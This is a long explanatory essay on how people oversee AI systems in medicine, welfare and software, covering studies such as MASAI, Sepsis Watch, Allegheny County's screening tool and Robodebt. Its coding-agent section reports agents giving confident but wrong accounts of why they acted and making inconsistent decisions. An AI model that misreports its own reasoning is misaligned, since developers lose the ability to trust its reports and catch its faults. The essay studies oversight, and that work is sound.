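In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised study of what happens when an AI system's reliability falls. Neely (2026) gives its main results in *A human in the loop is not a control*. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI, and the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

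Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, and the physicians still did not reliably override the AI.

The physicians' accuracy of 58% in the last block shows that they did not simply copy the AI. If the AI was wrong in every case of that block, as a reliability of 0% implies, they had to disagree with it to be right. Guessing would do almost as well, though, if there were only two possible answers. Yet most of the physicians did not report that the system had deteriorated, so getting individual cases right evidently doesn't guarantee that a person will notice a pattern in the errors.

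One group of physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the final block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. Psychologists call this approach cognitive forcing, and people often propose it to reduce automation bias, because a doctor who has already made a judgment has something to compare with the AI's output.

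This result does not establish that judging first makes doctors worse. Each group had few physicians, so some of the 13-point gap may be chance, and the result comes from one unusual block of a laboratory task. But Everett and colleagues also found little benefit in their trial from having doctors answer before they saw the AI's analysis. A hospital that requires doctors to judge first should therefore check whether the rule works, particularly since it takes up their time.

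Neely acknowledges other limits of the experiment. It tested a single diagnostic skill, 38% of participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. But an abrupt failure should be easier to notice than a gradual one, so the small number of physicians who reported it is not reassuring.

Even an excellent doctor may not see enough cases to notice smaller declines. Suppose a tool's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, and a doctor uses it on 40 patients a week. If she spots every error, she will find an average of two a week before the change and four afterwards. But even if the error rate had not changed, she would find four or more in about one week out of seven. If she spots only 40% of the errors, she will find none in about 45% of weeks before the change and 20% of weeks after it. She could therefore learn very little from one bad week.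 A hospital that compared 10,000 outputs with the patients' eventual diagnoses would find about 1,000 errors instead of 500, a difference too large to be chance.

Doctors may also be slow to learn from the AI errors they do see. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Someone who dismisses each error as an exception will not notice a pattern of errors.

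These results support making an organisation that can pool its cases responsible for detecting a decline in the AI's performance, while doctors concentrate on their own patients. But hospitals don't always do this job. Sánchez cites a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently, and that turned out to miss two-thirds of sepsis episodes.

Neely recommends that organisations test their reviewers by planting known errors among the outputs, measuring how many the reviewers catch, and setting thresholds at which a person must decide instead of the machine. This would give a hospital its own catch rate, which no published experiment can supply. The planted errors would have to be rare. If they made up a tenth of the cases, reviewers would get used to finding errors and probably catch more of them than usual, so the test would overstate their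 normal catch rate. The hospital would have to remove every planted error before it could affect a patient. It would also have to plant right answers that look suspicious, to find out how often reviewers wrongly change them.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

A reviewer's ability may also change after months of working with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

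In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. As part of a larger trial, the centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

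The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The rate fell at all four centres, although The Hospitalist reports that the size of the fall varied greatly.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the drop. The study had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI during the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. For example, patients in the later period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but adjustment only works for recorded differences, and the reason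 for the examination was missing for more than a third of the patients.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, raises two further problems. It is unclear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned to that group, so doctors or clinics might have influenced who was in it. The study also did not report withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. If doctors were busier and hurried this part, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

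The study's other measures are less clear. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods, and doctors found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight after. There was no sign of a decline in finding advanced adenomas or cancers, but both were too rare in the study to rule one out.

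Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have searched less actively because they were used to the software pointing things out, rather than lost any knowledge. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Zhou mentions a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. If that habit carried over to days without AI, it would explain the result, and it might be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill.

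A later Norwegian study found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers had taken it away. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (Polyps are growths of any kind, including adenomas.)

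Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after the AI was removed. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

The Norwegian study is larger and follows the same doctors for longer, but it does not directly contradict the Polish one. When researchers measured their work without AI, the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this may have made the effect in Poland stronger, and that the effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would not show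 whether doctors had become worse at finding them. AI did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, which may mean that they paid little attention to it and never came to rely on it.

The results for less experienced doctors are also hard to interpret because doctors at that stage would normally improve with practice, and their last-phase colonoscopies took place on average about 17 months after their first-phase ones. If AI had slowed their learning enough to cancel out that improvement, the study might have found no change. Pedersen and colleagues recognise this problem and see it in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues too. In that study, detection without AI did not fall after a hospital introduced the software. The doctors who already found the most adenomas kept improving, while those who found the fewest did not.

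Even if the Polish drop is real, a clinic might still benefit from using AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that, compared with never using AI, a clinic's detection rate is 8.1 points higher when AI is on and 6 points lower when it is off. The clinic would then find adenomas in more patients overall if it used AI for more than about 43% of colonoscopies. This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different patients and doctors. Real clinics may also gain less than the trials suggest. Zhou's hospital found no significant improvement in a three-month test and stopped using the software.

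The Polish result gives more reason to doubt that regular days without AI will preserve doctors' skills. The doctors in Poland already had such days, and their detection rate fell on those days. Practice without AI may still be better than none, but a hospital should not assume that one day a week will be enough.

These colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors judged cases without the AI, which matters if the system is down, but none measured whether doctors became worse at noticing its mistakes. A doctor could stay just as good at finding adenomas alone but get worse at finding those the software had missed, as the breast-screening readers did when they had AI prompts. To find out, researchers could test the same doctors on recordings with planted AI errors before they start using a system and again a year or two later, alongside a group that had not used it.

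Doctors who train with AI from the start need to be studied separately because they have no earlier skill to lose. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pools five trials with 3,158 patients, found that they detect more adenomas while the software is on. It is still unknown whether they will be able to work without it after training, and this question is the analysis's priority for future research.

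## What professionals do in working services

Unlike the doctors in most experiments with planted errors, professionals at work can open other records, call a colleague or question the client if their employer gives them the time. The five services in this table divided the work between people and software in very different ways.

| Service | Who checked what | What they could change | What the evidence covers |
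|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection hotline, Allegheny County | Call workers saw a risk score beside the family's records | Whether to investigate the family | Decisions on calls with miscalculated scores |
| Robodebt, Australia | Officers stopped checking most debts before the system issued them | Little, unless the person disputed the debt | Whether the debts were lawful |
| Sepsis Watch, Duke University Hospital | Nurses watched a list of patients at risk and telephoned doctors | Nurses chose when and how to pass on an alert, and doctors chose the treatment | The work that staff did to make the system usable |
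| Breast screening, Sweden | One or two radiologists read every scan, with AI support | Whether to call the woman back for tests | Cancers found, cancers missed and time spent reading |
| Coding agents | Developers checked plans, test results and code | The agent's instructions, its plan and the code | What developers told interviewers |

### Allegheny County's faulty risk scores

Anyone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who suspects child abuse or neglect can call a hotline. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" the call, or send a social worker to investigate the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has used public records on the children and adults involved, including their contact with welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services, to calculate a risk score for most calls. One model estimates each child's chance of being removed from home,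 and another the chance of a further call about the child. The tool converts these chances to a scale of 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child on either model.

If any child scores 18 or more for removal from home, the call gets a "mandatory screen-in" label, but the worker can still screen it out if a supervisor approves.

Some time after the launch, database queries were found to have been wrongly returning zeros for some of the models' inputs, so a family with a long history could look like a family with none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to find out whether workers followed wrong scores on real calls. They recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017. They left out calls that the county had to investigate by law and families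 already under investigation.

When the tool showed a score that was too low, workers largely compensated for the error. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Whatever score they saw, they were also about equally likely to screen in a call that should have had the mandatory label, even when the score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low.

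Workers did less well when the score was too high. They screened out 34% of all calls that carried the mandatory label, and 43% of those that carried it by mistake, so they distinguished wrong labels from right ones only slightly. These percentages only approximate a catch rate and a false override rate, because a high score is only one reason to investigate. For example, a worker may sensibly screen out a high-risk family that the county investigated last month.

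The type of fault may explain the difference. If a score was too low because history was missing, the worker could find that history in the county's records, but she had nothing so obvious to find when a score was too high.

Investigators' later decisions suggest that the workers were right to distrust the low scores. Among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those that should have scored higher, compared with 15% of the others. But nobody investigated the calls that workers screened out, so the study cannot show how many children they missed. The study also relies mainly on the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction.

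De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons for the good results. The workers heard the details of the call, and they had access to the original records and time to look at them. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so workers hired later might not do as well.

The workers seem to have judged the families without realising that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. But such a display might also have discouraged them from opening the original records, making them more likely to miss families whose scores were too low.

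The tool probably influenced decisions. Workers screened in about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among calls that should have received the mandatory label. Investigators opened a new case in 21% of investigations, up from 18%. The study had no comparison county, so something else could have caused these changes, but they make it unlikely that the workers avoided errors simply by ignoring the tool.

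In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues later looked at race over a longer period. They found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the screen-in rates for Black and white children, and that the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. The smaller gap shows that the workers' overrides had a consistent effect across many families, though it does not prove that each decision was better. In interviews, workers said they weighed the whole situation and allowed for things the tool could not take into account.

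Another 2022 study, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* by Anna Kawakami and colleagues, found that pressure from their organisation also affected how workers used the tool. Workers who need a supervisor's permission to disagree with the tool may not always request it.

### Robodebt and the missing payslips

The Allegheny workers could correct a score because they had other evidence about the family. The Australian benefits scheme known as Robodebt largely stopped collecting such evidence before it demanded money.

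Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI. Australians on benefits reported their income every fortnight, and their payments depended on it. When these reports did not match the tax office's figures for their annual earnings, a compliance officer at the Department of Human Services would look into the case, and could ask the person or an employer for payslips before deciding whether there was a debt. In 2015 and 2016, the department moved most of this work to an automated system, which asked the person to explain the mismatch. If they did not reply, or no longer had their payslips, the system spread their earnings evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

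Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 as her income in each of those 13 fortnights and require her to repay benefits she was entitled to.

In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averages alone, and the next year it promised refunds. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after the department pursued them for debts.

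The case is strong evidence against removing people, but the most important work was finding out what someone had earned in each fortnight. An officer who only had to approve the system's figure would have had no payslip to compare it with. Adding officers could not have made an unlawful rule lawful, and officers had sometimes used averages before the automated system existed.

Some staff did recognise the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the department's leadership in 2017 that it was claiming money people did not owe. The scheme continued for more than two years after her warning.

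### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Sepsis Watch, an AI system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, shows how much work can be needed between an alert and a doctor's decision. The hospital's emergency department has about 80,000 visits a year. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, the model uses test results, vital signs, medication and background information to estimate every hour a patient's chance of developing sepsis within the next four hours. A web application displays the patients. During a six-month pilot, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and seven were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*.

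At Duke, the alerts went to rapid response nurses, who normally help when a patient suddenly gets worse. The nurses monitored the application and phoned the emergency doctor about patients at risk, and the doctor decided what to do. This avoided adding another screen to a busy emergency department, but it required nurses to tell doctors which patients needed attention, roughly the reverse of the usual hierarchy.

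Madeleine Clare Elish, who developed the idea of the moral crumple zone, studied the system for two years with the sociologist Elizabeth Anne Watkins. Their study, *Repairing Innovation*, describes the nurses' efforts to fit the system into the hospital as "repair work". The nurses mostly had to repair relations between people. Some doctors responded to the calls with indifference or suspicion, according to the magazine article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. When they asked why the AI had flagged a patient, the nurse practitioner Dina Sarro had no good answer, because the warning came from an algorithm.

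The nurses learned the doctors' schedules and called when a doctor was likely to be receptive. They also discussed several patients in one call so that they would not seem to interrupt constantly. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* adds that this work was difficult and emotional, and took a toll on the nurses' well-being.

A calculation that counts only the doctor's time spent on review would leave out all of this. Grouping calls spares the doctor some interruptions, but the first patient on the nurse's list may have to wait until there are others to discuss. To reproduce Duke's system, a hospital would need to give nurses time for these conversations as well as install the software.

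The evidence is much better on how staff made Sepsis Watch usable than on whether it helped patients. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits it with improving compliance with treatment standards. But the percentages the review gives (62% of patients received antibiotics within three hours, and 90% had their blood cultures collected as required) come from before the hospital introduced the system, so they cannot show an improvement.

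The people who studied the system also worked closely with those who built it. Elish co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), an account by the development team. She and Sarro also co-wrote *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020). Working closely with the developers gave Elish unusual access to the hospital. It is also a reason to want an independent study of the results, although her account of the nurses' burden does not read as promotion.

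### Swedish breast screening

The best evidence for a measured effect on patients comes from MASAI, a large Swedish trial. In standard European screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial tested whether AI could replace some of the second readings without leaving more cancers undetected.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, commercial software rated each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). A radiologist read every scan, and a second radiologist also read those rated 10. The software also affected where radiologists looked, because it highlighted suspicious areas (The ASCO Post, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*).

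Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with no increase in false positives, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Most of the saving comes from reading fewer scans twice. If a tenth of scans are rated 10 and only those are read twice, 100 scans require 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45% fewer.

The main outcome in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson's *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

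The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a set margin, and it did. Some headlines overstated the difference in rates by calling it a 12% cut. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women, and with numbers that small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth. AusDoc also reports 21% fewer large tumours among the interval cancers, and 27% fewer cancers of types other than luminal A, which tends to grow slowly. These results are encouraging but rest on even fewer cases.

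Sensitivity, here the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 73.8% with double reading and, judging from the other results, about 80% with AI. The difference was statistically significant, according to epocrates. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

A higher detection rate can bring harm as well as benefit. The figures imply that screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that this group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the other 1.2 would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, so finding them would have exposed women to unnecessary treatment. Longer follow-up would help show how many there were of each.

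MASAI compared reading by two radiologists with a service in which AI usually replaced one of them, and the service with AI did at least as well with less work. The trial cannot show whether the remaining radiologist improved on the AI or made its results worse. That would require a third group in which the software cleared low-risk scans without anyone reading them. People who want to remove the professional can point out that halving the number of readers for most scans did no detectable harm, but every scan in the trial still had at least one reader.

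The trial does show that AI support need not be harmful overall, despite the laboratory results on wrong advice. Radiologists in the trial may well have overlooked some cancers because the software did not mark them, but if so, its correct marks and ratings helped them enough to make up for this. The result comes from one product in one country's screening programme, and AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. That article's headline is wrong, as its text describes the number of interval cancers as comparable.

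### Developers and their coding agents

A radiologist starts work after the AI has finished, but software developers can intervene much earlier because they tell their coding agents what to do. A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a programming task by itself, such as editing several files and running tests on them.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee AI agents. All of them used agents for professional work at least weekly, and most did so daily. The three researchers work at Microsoft. So did 12 of the developers, because people at other firms were reluctant to discuss their work.

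Developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. Some kept a file of instructions for each project or listed things the agent must never delete, while others used the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent and broke the task into pieces small enough to test separately. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent unsupervised, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

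Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers had given it small tasks, which it finished quickly. The agent's running account of its reasoning was also unreliable. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong 10% of the time about why it had done something, and said it always sounded confident. Developers who noticed trouble often relied on crude signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent midway often didn't work, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

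The developers spent more effort on reviewing the finished code, but how much effort depended on what the code was for. One developer approved every line because colleagues would rely on someone knowing exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reading someone else's code is slow, and a developer who wanted to change a font size spent a long time working out where to do it. If the agent fixed a mistake, the developer had to review the code again in case the agent had changed something else.

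To cope with the volume, developers used four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done;
- treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct;
- skimming the code, summaries or explanations for anything odd;
- trusting the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

Testing is the best of these, since a test checks what the code does rather than how plausible it looks. Developers can also run code many times before using it, which doctors cannot do with a diagnosis. But a test only covers what someone thought to test, and if the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

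Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is more worrying, because reviewers then check least where they know least. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". This would be recorded as human review, but the developer could not reliably have recognised a subtle mistake. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

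Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair, but the shortcuts can still let serious faults through. Interviews cannot show how often this happened, because people do not know about the faults they missed. The developers were also experienced and worked mainly for well-resourced firms, so the researchers expect others to find oversight harder. Small tasks also made oversight easier. A developer could not rely on checking everything at the end of a task that runs for hours.

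### Who keeps watching after launch

In the MASAI trial, researchers counted the cancers that radiologists missed. Most services have nobody doing this. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that described a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing.

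The article also claims that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live, which does not follow. A study, particularly one about accuracy, may leave out a committee that exists. The article does not name the review or its authors, so readers cannot check how the review chose its 12 studies or what it counted as formal oversight. Even if the 12 were a random sample and their reports were complete, finding no formal oversight in them would be compatible with up to about 22% of deployments having it.

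*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes RAPIDx AI, a trial at several hospitals that collected feedback from doctors and nurses during deployment and adapted the tool to each site. But only five of the 18 studies in that review reported using a formal framework to plan how to introduce the tool into practice, so structured planning still seems uncommon.

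Evaluations after launch also tend to measure what is easy to count. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) looks at research on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. One evaluation of 8,527 consultations measured documentation time and clinician burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. A randomised trial with 238 physicians also focused on efficiency. It mentioned occasional inaccuracies but had no systematic method for describing or resolving them. A hospital could not learn from such studies whether its doctors were signing more mistakes.

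Waiting for later audits or for users to complain is not enough for an AI agent built into a hospital's record system. The paper describes an alternative that combines controlled experiments, live feedback from clinicians, technical monitoring and a record of costs, so a clinician who notices a bad answer is one source of information among several.

Services that talk directly to clients need something similar, because nobody can read every conversation. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) draws on 350,000 conversations that people had with an AI coach between therapy sessions. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 29,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work. The paper warns that reviewing every message would tire clinicians and lead to errors, while occasional checks would probably miss important kinds of failure. It advises therapists to ask a service how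 often people review conversations, how it selects them and what happens when a reviewer finds a problem.

The paper also lists signs that the service is learning from its reviewers, such as changes to the thresholds for flagging a conversation, changes to the AI's responses, and growing agreement between automated and human checks. Growing agreement is the least convincing of these, because it could mean either that the automated checks have improved or that reviewers who see the automated verdict first have started to accept it. A service could tell the difference by hiding the verdict from reviewers on a random sample of conversations.

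## Professionals as collectors and checkers of data

Professionals influence an AI system long before it has any output to review, because they produce much of the data it uses. Cabitza, Campagner and Balsano explain in *Bridging the “last mile” gap between AI implementation and operation* that, apart from test results and images, medical models learn mainly from what doctors and other staff write down in their daily work. Studies they cite consistently find errors in about 5% of medical records.

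### From a patient to a data point

Before anyone collects data, someone has to choose what to measure. *The doctor's blind spot* describes a case that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019. American hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra care, but it predicted spending on their care rather than their illness. Black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The researchers estimated that this choice of measure more than halved the number of Black patients flagged for help. Checking the spending figures for errors would not have revealed the problem, because they could all have been correct.

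Someone then takes the reading or the picture. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 53 people who build AI for fields such as health, farming and credit. One interviewee explained that a drop of oil or water can blur an image enough for a model to mistake it for cancer. Eye disease models trained on clean images failed when new images had small specks of dust on them.

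A reading also needs context. A pulse of 120 is alarming in someone asleep and normal in someone who has just climbed the stairs. Even a missing entry can be informative. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which staff left entries blank because there was nothing wrong to report. A developer who took the blanks for carelessness and filled them with average values could make healthy patients look sicker than they were.

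Finally, someone labels the outcome, for instance by deciding whether a scan showed cancer. Specialists often disagree about these labels. Cabitza and colleagues call a set of labels reliable if 95% are right, and estimate that this takes at least nine raters who are each right about 85% of the time. A majority vote of five would be enough if the raters made their mistakes independently, but doctors tend to get the same hard cases wrong. In insurance, a developer told Sambasivan and colleagues that 10–15% of past decisions to accept or reject claims were wrong and that nobody could correct them. A model trained on those decisions may repeat the mistakes.

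The stage at which an error occurs affects who can catch it. The doctor in the sepsis case could correct a wrong breathing rate by looking at the patient, but she could not have discovered from one patient that an algorithm used spending as a measure of need, or that specialists had mislabelled a tenth of the cases it was trained on.

Professionals sometimes notice faults in an AI system's data when its outputs clash with what they know. In India, wildlife patrollers disputed a model's predictions of where poachers would strike. The developers worked through the problem with them and found that most of the poaching attacks were missing from the data. If the patrollers had simply followed the model, they might have left other areas open to poachers.

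### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and specialists elsewhere examine the pictures. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied 11 clinics that used Google's AI to examine the pictures. Google's own researchers led the fieldwork and visited the clinics regularly over eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

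Under the old system, nurses emailed pictures that looked normal in batches covering several weeks, and usually heard back one to two weeks later. Some sent worrying pictures by instant message and typically got an answer within days. Most nurses felt able to recognise disease but not to judge its severity. They hoped the AI would help them learn, and several wanted to use it to prove their readings right to doctors who dismissed them.

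The AI could give a result immediately, but its designers had set it to reject pictures below a certain quality to keep it from guessing. It rejected more than a fifth. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient whose picture failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected pictures showed no disease and the trip was unnecessary, and they lost time retaking or editing pictures. The system also had to upload each picture over the internet. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., but the clinic could screen only 10 of them in the first two hours.

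Earlier tests had not revealed this problem. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the algorithm on 25,326 pictures from Thailand's screening programme, but all of them were "gradable". If a model rejects 20% of pictures and is correct on 95% of the rest, only 76% of patients get a correct answer on the spot.

Accepting worse pictures would give more patients an answer, but more of the answers would be wrong, so the best threshold depends partly on what happens to patients whose pictures fail. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis*, a study of 1,052 primary care patients, describes how staff used drops to widen the pupils and took a second picture, and how a person could also read the images. This is easier on patients than a trip to another clinic. The Thai clinics might have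 spared some patients that trip by continuing to send rejected pictures to the ophthalmologist.

Beede and colleagues recommended changes to both the system and the conditions in the clinics, and argued for watching staff at work before deploying such a system widely. A later Thai study found the AI about as accurate as retina specialists (94.7% against 93.5%). But *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, still listed slow connections and trouble with cameras and their operators as problems without validated solutions.

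### Why data work is undervalued

Sambasivan and colleagues at Google Research use the term "data cascade" for the kind of trouble the Thai clinics had. They define it as a series of compounding events in which a data problem causes harm at later stages. Of the 53 developers, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two or three years to appear, by which time the system was in use.

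The developers knew that data mattered, but had little reason to spend time on it. New models lead to publications and jobs, while a cleaner dataset is hard to show to an employer or a client. University courses mostly use tidy datasets that someone else has prepared. Developers also usually judge a model by its accuracy on a test set, which measures how well the model fits the data but reveals little about whether the data represents the real world well.

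The nurses, farmers and patrollers who collected the data had even less reason to care. Developers often added data collection to these workers' existing duties without paying them properly for it. One community health worker in India lost motivation because she earned 3,000 rupees a month whether or not she collected good data. In another Indian project, 25–30% of doctors' recordings were too short to use, and the developers had to explain why the length mattered. A few field workers made up data.

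Higher pay did not reliably solve this, because large payments sometimes led people to collect too many examples of one kind, which skewed the data. One developer got better results by showing collectors the quality of their data as they entered it. He also recognised that a clinician who spends a long time typing is not paying attention to the patient.

These accounts come from developers, whom the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, and not from the people who collected the data. A nurse might blame a badly designed form or an impossible workload for problems that a developer attributes to poor "data literacy". Cabitza and colleagues are more sympathetic to clinicians. They would accept that clinicians can record only so much, ask them for fewer items, and highlight the form fields on which clinicians most often disagree.

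The underlying difficulty is that the people who do the work are not the ones who benefit from it. A hospital that buys an AI system can budget for the time its staff will spend supplying it with data, much as it would for the calls that Duke's nurses had to make. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to keep their input data relevant and representative, but nurses still need time to do this.

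### Nurses' worry as a signal

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the usual measurements show it. They may notice that he is paler, needs slightly more oxygen, seems a little less alert, or that his blood pressure recovers slowly after they turn him. A worried nurse then checks him more often than the rules require and writes more comments. Other staff rarely look at those comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. On a paper chart, she could circle a number in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, but electronic records have no equally visible substitute.

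The CONCERN early-warning system uses this behaviour to estimate a patient's risk of deteriorating within 24 hours. It analyses when and how often nurses record observations and what they write. Every hour, it updates a green, yellow or red icon that the patient's nurses and doctors can all see.

*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, by Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), reports a trial of CONCERN in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States between 2020 and 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 37 units to display the icon and 37 to carry on as usual, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. Their earlier preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), describes the method in detail.

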